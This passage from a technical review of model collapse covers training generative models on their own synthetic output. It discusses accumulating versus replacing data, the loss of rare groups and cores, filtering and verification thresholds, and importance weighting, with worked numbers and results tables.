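| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Dataset size explains only part of the difference. When the team trained the first model in the table on equally large datasets under replacement, its loss in generation 4 was 2.18.

The improvement under accumulation is weak evidence that the synthetic stories were useful, because those models also trained longer. On a fifth of the stories, four generations of accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Training the first model for three passes through the same original stories instead of one lowered it to 1.99.

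For a diffusion model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, loss rose under replacement and stayed roughly constant under accumulation. For variational autoencoders trained on faces, error kept rising even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The model could still reconstruct glasses from a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had not lost them completely.

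### Training on a fixed budget

Accumulation requires more computing each generation because the training set grows. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of constant size. If each generation adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, only about 1% of that sample is real by generation 100. In five settings, including regression and language models, error was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

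They also proved what full accumulation does to a bell curve. With n examples per batch, the expected variance approaches

σ₀² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

where σ₀² is the original variance. For n = 100, this preserves 98.4% of it, compared with about 36% in a typical run after 100 generations of replacement.

In a separate experiment, Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on mixtures of real and synthetic answers to instructions. With 1,024 real answers or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones reduced the loss. With more than that, adding synthetic answers almost always increased it. The number and share of real answers both had statistically significant effects, but the number alone explained 59% of the variation in loss, compared with 34% for the share alone.

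### When more data stop reducing error

Dohmatob and colleagues studied a single round of training on mixed data. In their regression model, real labels follow one relationship, w₁, and synthetic labels follow a slightly different one, w₂. If a share p of the data is synthetic, a model with plenty of data ends up close to the weighted average

(1 − p)w₁ + p·w₂,

which differs from w₁ by p(w₂ − w₁). The squared error therefore can't fall below about p² times the squared distance between w₁ and w₂ (for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance). Their full formula adds this term to the usual errors from limited data and from constraints on the model. More data reduce the usual errors but leave the extra term unchanged.

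For example, suppose the true slope of a line is 2, the synthetic data have a slope of 1.8, and the noise has variance 1. With 10% synthetic data, the fitted slope approaches 1.98, for a squared error of 0.0004. With 100 examples, this is too small to notice beside the error from limited data, which is about 0.01. With a million examples, the error from limited data falls to 0.000001, and discarding the synthetic data would reduce the total error by a factor of about 360.

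"Collapse" here means that adding more data eventually stops reducing the error, though the model may still be very good. In the same example, the minimum error with 1% synthetic data is 0.000004. The paper gives 1% as an example of a harmful share, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with 0.1%. The theory applies to any fixed share, so both figures are consistent with it, but the minimum error shrinks with the square of the share.

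In Gerstgrasser's regression example, the error is stable at 0.18 after 100 generations of accumulation. The same amount of real data would have reduced it to 0.001. The 99 synthetic batches therefore didn't raise the error beyond the 64% limit, but they didn't reduce it either.

Dohmatob's team also found that larger models usually degrade more when the synthetic data are poor. Once a model has more parameters than training examples, increasing its size can reduce the problem but never removes it entirely.

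### Eight definitions of model collapse

Researchers disagree partly because they define "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. The table lists each definition with the evidence on whether keeping the original data prevents that kind of collapse.

| Definition of collapse | Evidence when the original data are kept |
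|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | None of Gerstgrasser's language models showed this, but papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined |
| Average error rises at all | It can rise, by up to 64% in the regression model |
| Average error grows without limit | Accumulation prevents this in regression and for bell curves |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | Accumulation prevents this for bell curves if the generator samples without bias |
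| Error falls more slowly as data grow | Dohmatob's result shows that a fixed share of mismatched data can cause this |
| Modes vanish or blend together | Generated faces kept their main variation, such as gender |
| Rare cases vanish | Glasses largely disappeared from generated faces |
| The generator invents cases that don't occur in reality | Average loss doesn't measure this directly |

Two teams can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept all their real face images, FID doubled by the fifth generation and then, on Schaeffer's reading, levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because quality had declined, while Gerstgrasser's team said accumulation had avoided collapse because the decline had stopped.

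*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds another definition of collapse, based on how likely a single sequence of models is to end up far from the truth. This is sensible because developers train only one sequence, and an average over many can hide collapse, as it did for the bell curve's variance under replacement.

Schaeffer's team concludes that catastrophic or unlimited growth in error is unlikely if data accumulate, but that models will lose some rare cases and modes. Schaeffer also worked on both accumulation papers, so the team's conclusion is not neutral, though it fits the evidence fairly well. In the model that counts species, the expected time until one species fills the whole dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size and its entropy, a measure of its variety. The team calculates that people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse.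 This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rarest species in the same model can disappear in the first generation.

### How little real data is enough

Several researchers have sought the minimum amount of real data that prevents collapse. According to Dohmatob's team, Seddik and colleagues (2024) derived upper limits on the amount of synthetic data for discrete distributions, such as those over tokens. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that retraining is stable if enough of the data are real and the first model is already good. Schaeffer's team objects that this proof also requires each model to start from its predecessor's parameters, which they say no leading developer does. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, found that a constant proportion of real data ensures convergence for transformers, the usual design for language models, when they learn from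 examples in a prompt.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, derived an exact condition. They fit a bell curve, possibly in many dimensions, to all the data collected so far. Each new batch mixes fresh real examples with output from the latest fit, and the fitting procedure can't tell them apart. The fit converges to the truth if and only if the sum over all rounds of

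(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data)

is infinite. If the batches are equally large, the second factor is roughly 1/t in round t. A constant real share r then gives about r(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so any constant share above zero is enough. The real share can even fall towards zero if it does so slowly. A share of 1/ln(t) works for large t, but 1/√t falls too fast.

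But convergence can be impractically slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of examples, as it would with real data alone. If the synthetic share α is more than half, the error falls only as N^(−2(1−α)). Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much at 99%.

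A fixed synthetic share doesn't stop progress in Turgeman and Tirer's setting because their generator improves as the data grow, so the mismatch between synthetic and real data disappears. Dohmatob's team found that a fixed share does stop progress, but they kept that mismatch fixed. Real generators probably fall between these two cases. Newer ones are better, but more data won't necessarily fix a narrow style that comes from preference training.

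### One real example per round

An even smaller amount of real data can prevent collapse in some models. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, which are fairly simple distributions that include bell curves and the Poisson distribution. Each round, they refit the model by maximum likelihood to M of its own samples and m outside examples. The model ends up producing only a few possibilities when m = 0, but one outside example per round can prevent collapse even if M is enormous. Building a preference for certain parameter values into the fitting procedure can also help, although in their Poisson example it failed without outside data.

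The paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that one outside example prevents collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues write more cautiously in their preprint that the effect depends on the model and the outside data, and that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they assume.

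Avoiding collapse in this sense also doesn't make a model accurate. Suppose the model is a bell curve with a known variance of 1, and it needs to learn only the mean. The long-run variance of its estimate is

(M + m) / (m(2M + m)),

which is about 1/(2m) when M is large. With one real example per round, the estimate wanders around the truth as if someone had computed it from two real examples, even if the model also trains on a billion of its own samples each time. In the camera-trap collection, one random real photograph per round would bring in a deer only about once in 308 rounds.

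The outside data don't always have to be real to prevent collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its source is stable, but a model with even an indirect link to an unstable source generally collapses.

### Diffusion models and errors that repeat every round

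Turgeman and Tirer tested their theory on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. When each new batch contained some real pictures, FID was better than its starting value in every round. When new batches were entirely synthetic, FID never improved but stayed bounded. With a large synthetic share, however, FID eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that their simple model and training procedure may be responsible.

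*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a loop in which every training set contains a fixed share of fresh real data, with the rest generated by the latest model. It identifies four sources of error and first isolates truncation, the error from cutting the diffusion process short. Truncation alone makes the models drift away from the real distribution, despite the fresh data.

The earlier example of sampling bias shows how fresh data can limit a repeated error without removing it. Suppose a generator's output always has 80% of the variance of its training data. If a share r of each training set is fresh real data with variance 1, and the latest generator supplies the rest, the variance of the training set settles at

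r / (1 − 0.8(1 − r)).

The variance is 0.83 when half the data are real and 0.36 when a tenth are. Accumulating synthetic data without adding fresh real data only delays the loss. With one real batch, the variance is 0.67 in a pool of ten equal batches and 0.43 in a pool of 100, and it keeps falling slowly towards zero as the pool grows. Gerstgrasser's bound and Kazdan's limit don't apply here because both assume a generator without this kind of bias.

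### How much of the web AI has written

All these conditions depend on how much synthetic data a training set contains. For the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection model on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so a small part of the 10% is probably false alarms. In the 2026 samples, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

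Old pages lower the overall figure. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, more than a third showed signs of AI. That share is less certain than the overall figure because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic share describes each new batch, so the figure for newer pages is the closer match. That figure is one third, which is below the one-half threshold, so error would fall at the normal rate. In their model, every three pooled examples would eventually be worth about one real example, and removing all the synthetic examples would halve the squared error. If the share of AI text among new pages keeps rising and passes one half, filtering would become much more valuable.

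Pew's count of web pages does not, however, measure how much of a training set is synthetic. Developers train on tokens rather than pages, and they filter out a large part of what they collect. They also deliberately add synthetic text, such as rewritten web pages, so a training set can contain far more of it than the web does. In addition, a page that someone wrote and then polished with a chatbot may still contain new human information, whereas the theory treats synthetic examples as only samples from a model.

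Measuring the share of synthetic text in a particular collection is also difficult. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. According to Schaeffer's team, leading developers have a simple safeguard in the large collections of text they already hold from when people had written most of the web.

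## Loss of rare groups over repeated retraining

Keeping real data in every training set can stop a model's average error from growing, but its output for rare groups can still get worse. A group may shrink until the model no longer generates it. Or it may keep its share of the output but lose its most typical members, in which case counting the examples in each group would not reveal the loss.

### Groups that vanish from generated faces

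In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained sequences of generators, each on the previous one's output. They also trained a classifier on each generator's pictures, using labels from the previous classifier. Two of their datasets contained digits, which they coloured to create two artificial groups, and two contained faces.

On CelebA, the classifier predicted whether a face carried the label "attractive", and the groups were based on gender. The disadvantaged group's share of the generated faces eventually fell to zero. The classifier's accuracy started low and fell by 15%. The generated images became useless as training data by generation 15 for handwritten digits, by generation 5 for house numbers, and between generations 1 and 5 for faces.

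Group balance did not reliably show this damage. The handwritten digits all drifted towards something like an 8, but the two colour groups stayed about equal in size. On FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race and gender, the pictures deteriorated badly while the group proportions held steady. Testing each classifier against its predecessor's labels was even more misleading. The new classifier seemed almost 100% accurate and equally good for both groups because it had learned its predecessor's mistakes.

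Wyllie and colleagues tested a correction called STAR, which adjusts each training batch:

1. Draw a pool of examples somewhat larger than the batch, usually by 25%.
2. Have classifiers trained on the original data identify each example's group, and use a classifier to assign its label.
3. Fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label.
4. If a combination has too few examples, fill the empty places at random from the rest of the pool.

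Applying STAR to the generators preserved the balance of groups and labels better than applying it only to the classifiers, though it reduced accuracy somewhat on two datasets. STAR can't do much for a very scarce group, because with a pool 25% larger than the batch, a group's share of the batch can be at most 1.25 times its share of the pool. It can hold a scarce group steady only if each new generator reduces the group's share by no more than a fifth, and it can't restore a group that has vanished. On FairFace, the generators produced too few examples of the smallest groups to fill the quotas, and large differences between races remained. Wyllie's team warns that reusing the same few examples may speed up collapse in that part of the distribution.

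### Bags that keep their share but lose their core

A quota also assumes that examples labelled as belonging to a group are good examples of it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tested what happens when they aren't. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one. Their definitions were as follows:

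- The rare region contains every picture that a fixed classifier labels as a bag.
- The core is the part of that region where the classifier is at least as confident as it is for the median correctly classified real bag. About half of real bags belong to it.
- A sequence of models fails if, after six rounds of retraining, the core's share of the output is less than half its share of the real data.

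In the main experiment, bags made up 20% of the real data, so they were not especially rare. The core made up about 10%, which puts the failure threshold at about 5%. Each model trained without labels on 128 pictures, 72 of them new real ones and 56 from the previous model. Before reusing the synthetic pictures, the researchers added random noise to the eight-number code from which the generator produces each one.

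After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the core had fallen to 57% of its real share. Without the added noise, the core kept 82% of its real share. The noise therefore caused much of the loss, and the 57% figure shouldn't be read as typical of ordinary retraining. Although that average lies above the failure threshold, about 35% of the sequences failed.

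### Why the category grows while its core shrinks

A region's share changes by its inflow minus its outflow. Suppose the data is 80% T-shirts and 20% bags, and noise pushes 5% of each across the border between them. The bag region gains four percentage points and loses one, so its share rises to 23%. The core is a small, dense area with fewer examples around it, so noise moves more pictures out of it than in, and its share falls.

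Zhang, Du and Luhan recorded both flows. The table gives averages over the six rounds.

| Share of the 56 synthetic pictures | Before noise | After noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as bags | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| In the core | 6.5% | 2.8% |

Together with the 72 real pictures, this gives a training set with about 28 bags, compared with 26 in a purely real set of the same size. But it has only about 9 core bags, compared with 13. STAR would count all 28 as bags, including any that began as T-shirts.

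These flows don't depend on the size of the dataset. A larger training set would make the core less likely to disappear by chance, but the average loss would remain if the noise moved the same share of pictures.

The number of examples that cross the border depends on how the noise is spread among them as well as on its total amount. In tests with points on a plane, the researchers compared adding noise with standard deviation σ to every synthetic point with adding noise of 2σ to a quarter of them, which gives the same average variance. A point at distance d from the border crosses it with probability Q(d/σ) under the first policy and ¼Q(d/2σ) under the second, where Q is the upper tail of a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.9, these probabilities are 29% and 10% at a distance of 0.5, but 0.04% and 1.2% at a distance of 3. They are equal at a distance of about 1.46.

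More crossing can even make the core look safer. In the same tests, with 40 real points out of 128 and a rare group of 5%, the core failed in 26% of sequences when every synthetic point received noise and in 52% when only a quarter did. When the rare group made up only 0.6%, these figures fell to 2.5% and 11%. Rarer groups are surely not safer, so the core count probably included common points that had landed inside the core, where a few of them are enough to keep a tiny share above its threshold.

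### Forecasting six rounds from single rounds

Estimating how often the core fails would normally require running hundreds of sequences for every mix of real and synthetic data. Zhang, Du and Luhan instead measure how a generator responds to one round of training and calculate the rest:

1. Run a small number of pilot sequences at a few settings and save the models' outputs.
2. Use the saved outputs and real examples to assemble training sets with different numbers of rare examples.
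3. Train a new generator on each set, once. Record what share of its output falls in the rare region and the core, with and without noise.
4. For each possible number of rare examples, use these results to calculate the probability of every possible number in the next training set.
5. Repeat the calculation for six rounds, then use the single-round results again to find how often a generator trained on the final counts would fail.

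The fourth step uses the fact that each training set combines three independent samples. If it contains m real examples, n unaltered synthetic ones and u noisy ones, the next count of rare examples is

K = Bin(m, p) + Bin(n, q) + Bin(u, q′),

where Bin(m, p) is the number of successes in m trials with probability p. Here p, q and q′ are the rare region's shares of the real data, the generator's output and the noisy output. Averaging over the generators trained in step 3 gives a table P of probabilities for moving from one count to another. The forecast is

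risk = μ · P₀ · P₁ · … · P₅ · h,

where μ lists the probabilities of the starting counts and h gives the chance of failure for each final count.

The researchers fixed their forecasts before running new sequences to check them. The table shows the results for Fashion-MNIST with 20% bags. The last column comes from a simpler method that assumes each generator exactly reproduces the shares in its training set.

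| Noise | Real pictures, of 128 | Sequences that failed | Forecast | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| No | 72 | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Yes | 72 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| Yes | 112 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The forecasts were wrong by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 for the simpler method. However, an engineer who would accept a 20% risk of failure would have made the same four decisions with either method.

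The forecast also took less computing. In a separate test without noise, its average error was 4.0 points after 5,694 training runs, compared with 6.4 points after 18,816 runs for interpolating between full sequences. However, the single-round measurements apply only to the kind of noise present when they were made. Measurements made without noise predicted a failure rate of 8.8% for the third row of the table, but the true rate was 35.4%.

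### Where the forecast failed

The researchers also tried ten kinds of generator on two-dimensional data. Nine of them, including an ordinary diffusion model with the DDPM sampler, had average errors between 2.6 and 5.7 points. The tenth, a diffusion model with the standard DDIM sampler, had an average error of 16.4 points.

The method assumes that a generator trained on a given number of rare examples behaves the same way in round six as in round one. DDIM violated this assumption because its outputs included more outliers in every round. By round six, outliers made up 47% of its output on the rare side of the border. Cutting sampling short reduced that share to 12.5% and the forecast error to 4.9 points.

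To detect such drift in advance, the team measured how the core's share of the rare region changed between rounds three and five. This measure clearly identified DDIM, but the team had chosen the thresholds after seeing DDIM's results. They then applied the test to five other generators before checking the forecasts. They classed four as stable based on the test, but only two of those met every accuracy requirement. The other two failed because the forecast put one or two settings on the wrong side of the 20% risk limit.

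All of this evidence comes from small experiments. Each round used 128 examples, and the image experiments covered one pair of classes. The definitions and the accounting of flows would still make sense for a large image generator, but the failure rates and forecast errors may differ.

### What diffusion models lose first

A diffusion model can blur a group's core even without added noise, because its sampler stops slightly early. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* isolates this truncation error, assuming the model makes no others, and splits the distribution into components of increasing degree. Low-degree components describe the distribution's average and overall spread, while high-degree components describe fine structure, such as a narrow peak around a small group.

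In this idealised setting, stopping early multiplies the component of degree k by ρ^k, where ρ is slightly below 1. If a share r of each training set is fresh real data and the rest comes from the latest model, the component settles at

rρ^k / (1 − (1 − r)ρ^k)

of its true size. The table uses ρ = 0.99 and 10% fresh data.

| Degree | Left after the first model | Left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
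| 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 49% |
| 50 | 61% | 13% |

Fine structure therefore disappears first and most completely, while the average barely changes. With 50% fresh data, the component of degree 50 would settle at 43%. As another remedy, the paper proposes stopping the sampler a little later in each generation so that the blurring no longer builds up. This works in theory when the model makes no other errors, but the DDIM result suggests a risk, since stopping the sampler early kept its outliers under control.

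Degrees don't correspond neatly to visible features such as handles or glasses, so the calculation can't predict which ones an image generator will drop. Retraining can also make features too common. In the simpler models that Jangjoo and colleagues studied, it amplifies some features while others disappear, according to ICTP, a physics institute involved in the work.

### What to monitor besides group counts

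Someone who retrains a generator should compare each group's core with its share of the original real data, not with the previous round. The ratio of core to group is especially useful. About half of real bags are in the core, but in the noisy Fashion-MNIST experiment fewer than 29% of generated bags were. A rise well above one half is also a warning, because a generator biased towards typical pictures would put nearly all its bags in the core and lose the unusual ones.

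These measurements need more pictures than a small training set contains. In a sample of 128, a core share of 10% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so a fall to 5.7% could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 generated pictures, the standard error is 0.3 points.

If anything alters the synthetic examples between rounds, the engineer can classify each one before and after the change and count how many enter and leave each region. The net change can be small even when many examples that belong in a region have been replaced by ones that don't.

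Variety within the group also matters, because a core full of near-identical bags would pass all these checks. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that the entropy of the training data falls over repeated rounds as diffusion models shift from producing new pictures to memorising old ones. Selecting training examples to keep entropy high reduced the problem, but the selection takes a lot of computation.

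Finally, each group needs its own test on real examples. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) does this with biographies labelled by gender and occupation. It retrains a small Qwen model on synthetic biographies, then measures whether the model predicts text about one gender better than text about the other and whether it identifies occupations equally well for both. An engineer can run tests like these after every round, as long as the real examples and their labels stay fixed and never come from an earlier model.

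## Filtering, checking and reweighting synthetic examples

When monitoring shows that synthetic data have gone wrong, the most common correction is to discard bad examples before training. Filtering can turn a poor generator's output into good training data, but it can also remove the rare cases the data were meant to supply.

### How good a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a generator that labels examples and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A filter, which they call a verifier, keeps each correctly labelled example with probability φ and each wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. The surviving data then contain correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so correct labels are in the majority when

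p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

For two classes and unlimited data, they proved that a simple classifier trained on the filtered examples is as good as possible when the generator's error rate is below this threshold, and learns the opposite of the truth when it is above. Suppose the generator mislabels 60% of its examples. Without a filter, correct and wrong examples are kept at the same rate, so ψ/φ is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and training fails. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones lowers ψ/φ to 1/3, which raises the threshold to 0.75, and training succeeds.

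The condition uses averages over the whole dataset, so the dataset can be well below the threshold even when most of the surviving labels for a rare group are wrong. A flexible model could then learn that group wrongly.

Feng's team tested the idea on a small transformer trained on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space). It got within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. The model could often produce a correct answer but often failed to rank it first. Among 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate the model rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

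The team then trained new models on up to 10 million of the first model's answers. With no filter, the new models did worse than the first one. Keeping only correct answers nearly doubled accuracy. With 10 million examples, new models began to beat the original when the threshold in the formula reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. The team describes 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80. The formula probably overestimated how strict the filter had to be, because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas each example in a two-class problem has only one possible wrong label.

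### Checking mathematics and code

Filters work best where a program can check correctness, because ψ can then be close to zero with little effort. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run code against tests. The correctness of a summary is harder to check.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a set of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones worked better than training on the full set of human summaries. This is less surprising given that the final score also measured shared words and the filter needed a human summary for every article. A stronger model is not necessarily a better filter. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to choose the training summaries worked about as well as choosing them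 at random, and less well than letting Llama 2 choose from its own.

Even a perfect check doesn't remove repetition, because a thousand correct programs that use the same method all pass. It also skews the examples towards easy problems. If a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and attempts equal numbers of each, hard problems make up only a tenth of its correct solutions. More attempts help, since 20 attempts at a hard problem would produce at least one correct solution 88% of the time.

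Checks are imperfect in practice, especially when a language model writes both the tests and the solutions. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic solutions and a fixed set of other data, varying how they chose the solutions. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the share of benchmark problems the model solved by 3 percentage points. Requiring more than two lowered it again, and the stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. In a separate comparison, a training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems led to a score 6 points higher than one with 20% hard and 40% easy problems.

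Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring 100%. On one difficult benchmark, however, relaxing the rule helped only when the tests were thorough, and hurt slightly when they were basic. Strict filters probably do harm by rejecting correct solutions. Of the solutions that failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts, though some of these may still be wrong, since the experts' tests can miss errors too.

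Checking can still help. Gureja's team trained models on the same 41,000 problems with either passing or failing solutions, and the model trained on passing solutions was 3 points better. *Terminal-Universe* (2026), which generates command-line tasks for AI agents, also reports a gain from checking on its harder tasks. Training on the 3,500 attempts that passed gave a score of 55.4, compared with 53.2 for training on all 7,100, though the difference is about as large as the reported uncertainty. On easier tasks, the scores were nearly equal.

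A developer may therefore want to filter for variety as well as correctness. In experiments with synthetic maths problems, *SPARQ* (2025) found that filtering for quality helped on problems like those in the training set, and filtering for diversity helped on unfamiliar ones. Filtering for both worked best overall.

### How a lenient filter halves a rare group

Suppose a rare group makes up 5% of 10,000 synthetic examples, and a filter accepts 90% of common examples and 50% of rare ones. It keeps 8,550 common examples and 250 rare ones, so the group's share falls to 250/8,800, or about 2.8%. The filter looks lenient because it accepts 88% of the data. If a new generator reproduces the filtered data exactly each time and the same filter is applied to its output, each round multiplies the odds of a rare example by 5/9. After five rounds of filtering, the group's share is about 0.3%.

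Filters for human images can cause this kind of loss. In *SynthFaces* (2026), a face-similarity filter removed the tails of the distribution for some race labels. The average nearest-neighbour distance between faces fell from 0.355 to 0.295, slightly below the 0.305 of the real training data. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) found that a filter in a construction-robotics project selectively rejected one group of body poses. It also warns that the pose labels used to audit the rejected examples can be unreliable. Comparing acceptance rates by group is still the obvious check, but someone should also look at a sample of the rejected examples.

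Repeatedly training a model on filtered synthetic data moves it towards whatever the filter accepts. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved this for linear regression. If the true slope of a line is 2 and the filter accepts points close to a line with slope 1.8, a model that starts at 2.3 will improve as it approaches 2, then get worse as it moves on to 1.8. With a stricter filter, the model still ends at 1.8 but gets there faster.

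They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The filter, which had learned from 60,000 real digits, kept the 10% of pictures that looked most real. FID reached 21.17, versus 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Retraining without a filter severely degraded the generator. Much of the improvement presumably came from the real digits the filter had seen, since performance plateaued early or declined when the filter was trained on fewer of them. They applied the 10% quota to each digit separately because easy digits would otherwise have dominated, but they report that the filter still disproportionately rejected modes that were harder to generate.

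### Filters that know only part of the data

The problem is worse when the filter's reference data are incomplete, as they might be at a hospital that sees few patients of a particular kind. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that selection can then cause collapse even if all the original data stay in the training set.

Their proof concerns data that follow a bell curve. Accumulation normally preserves nearly all the variance, but a filter that keeps only the examples closest to some target makes each new batch narrower than the pool it joins. The pool's variance then shrinks towards zero roughly as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ (not the same quantity as Feng's ψ) is larger for stricter filters. If the filter keeps the quarter of examples nearest the centre and each batch is large, the variance falls to about 10%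 of its original value after 10 rounds and 1.2% after 100, even though the pool still contains the real batch.

For their image experiments, they divided real pictures unevenly among ten parties, so that each party's collection was skewed. A diffusion model generated candidates, a filter kept a quarter of them, and the next model trained on a sample from the pool of accumulated pictures. Unlike in the proof, this pool contained no real pictures. The table shows results after ten rounds.

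| How the pictures were selected | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | CelebA FID | CelebA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centre of local real pictures | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Best match to the spread of local real pictures | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Combined scores from all ten parties | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, both local filters did worse than random selection. They helped on faces, probably because even a skewed set of faces shows what a face looks like. On a third dataset, FID was worse but recall was slightly better. Filtering reduced the damage when each party's pictures were a representative sample.

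The method in the last row lets parties score candidates without exchanging their real images. Each party works with the generator's owner to build a stand-in dataset partway between the real and synthetic data, and the selection rule gives less credit for adding more of what a party already has. Qiao and colleagues warn that the result can still reflect a bias shared by most of the parties. The method also cannot protect a group that is missing from every party's data.

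### Importance weighting

Instead of discarding examples, a developer can make some of them count more during training. Let p(x) be the probability of example x in the target distribution, g(x) its probability in the synthetic data, and ℓ(x) the model's loss on it. The aim is a low average loss on the target, which is

Σ p(x) ℓ(x) = Σ g(x) · [p(x)/g(x)] · ℓ(x).

The right-hand side is an average over synthetic examples, each weighted by w(x) = p(x)/g(x). In the earlier example, a group that fell from 5% to 2.8% gets a weight of about 1.76, and the common examples get about 0.98. With these weights, the group again makes up 5% of the data.

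The equation holds only if g(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is above zero. If the generator never produces a deer, there is no synthetic deer example to give extra weight to, so the weighted average leaves deer out.

If a group has only a few examples and they get large weights, the result depends heavily on which ones the generator happened to produce. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. The table assumes 10,000 synthetic examples and a group that should make up 5%.

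| Group's share of the synthetic data | Expected examples | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 284 | 1.76 | about 9,800 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 10 | about 7,100 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 100 | about 1,700 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 10,000 |

The last row shows why effective sample size can't test coverage. When the group is missing, the remaining examples all have equal weights, so the effective sample size equals the actual number of examples.

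Nobody knows p and g, so developers estimate their ratio from real and synthetic examples. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025), a project on film recommendations, trains a classifier to distinguish human-written plot descriptions from synthetic ones. If the two sets are equally large, the weight is the classifier's probability of "human" divided by its probability of "synthetic". The project limits the weights to a fixed range for stability. This reduces variance but brings back some of the original error. With a limit of 10, the group in the third row would count as about 0.5% of the data.

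*Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) describes a method that estimates the target and synthetic densities and keeps the driving scenes with the highest ratio of target to synthetic density. This finds scenes that the synthetic data under-represent, but unlike weighting, keeping only the top scores doesn't reproduce the target frequencies.

A related ratio can help find regions that the generator misses. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares each density with an average of the densities. If p is the density of the real data and g is the generator's, the ratio p/(½p + ½g) never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 where real examples occur but the generator produces none. The paper found biases in every generator it examined, including those whose individual samples looked realistic. The calculation still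 needs real examples from the missing region.

### Steering a diffusion model towards unusual pictures

Filtering wastes computation when the wanted examples are rare. If one picture in 1,000 is useful, a developer has to generate about 1,000 for each one kept. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) criticises the usual approach of generating first and pruning later for this waste. Steering the generator during sampling could avoid it.

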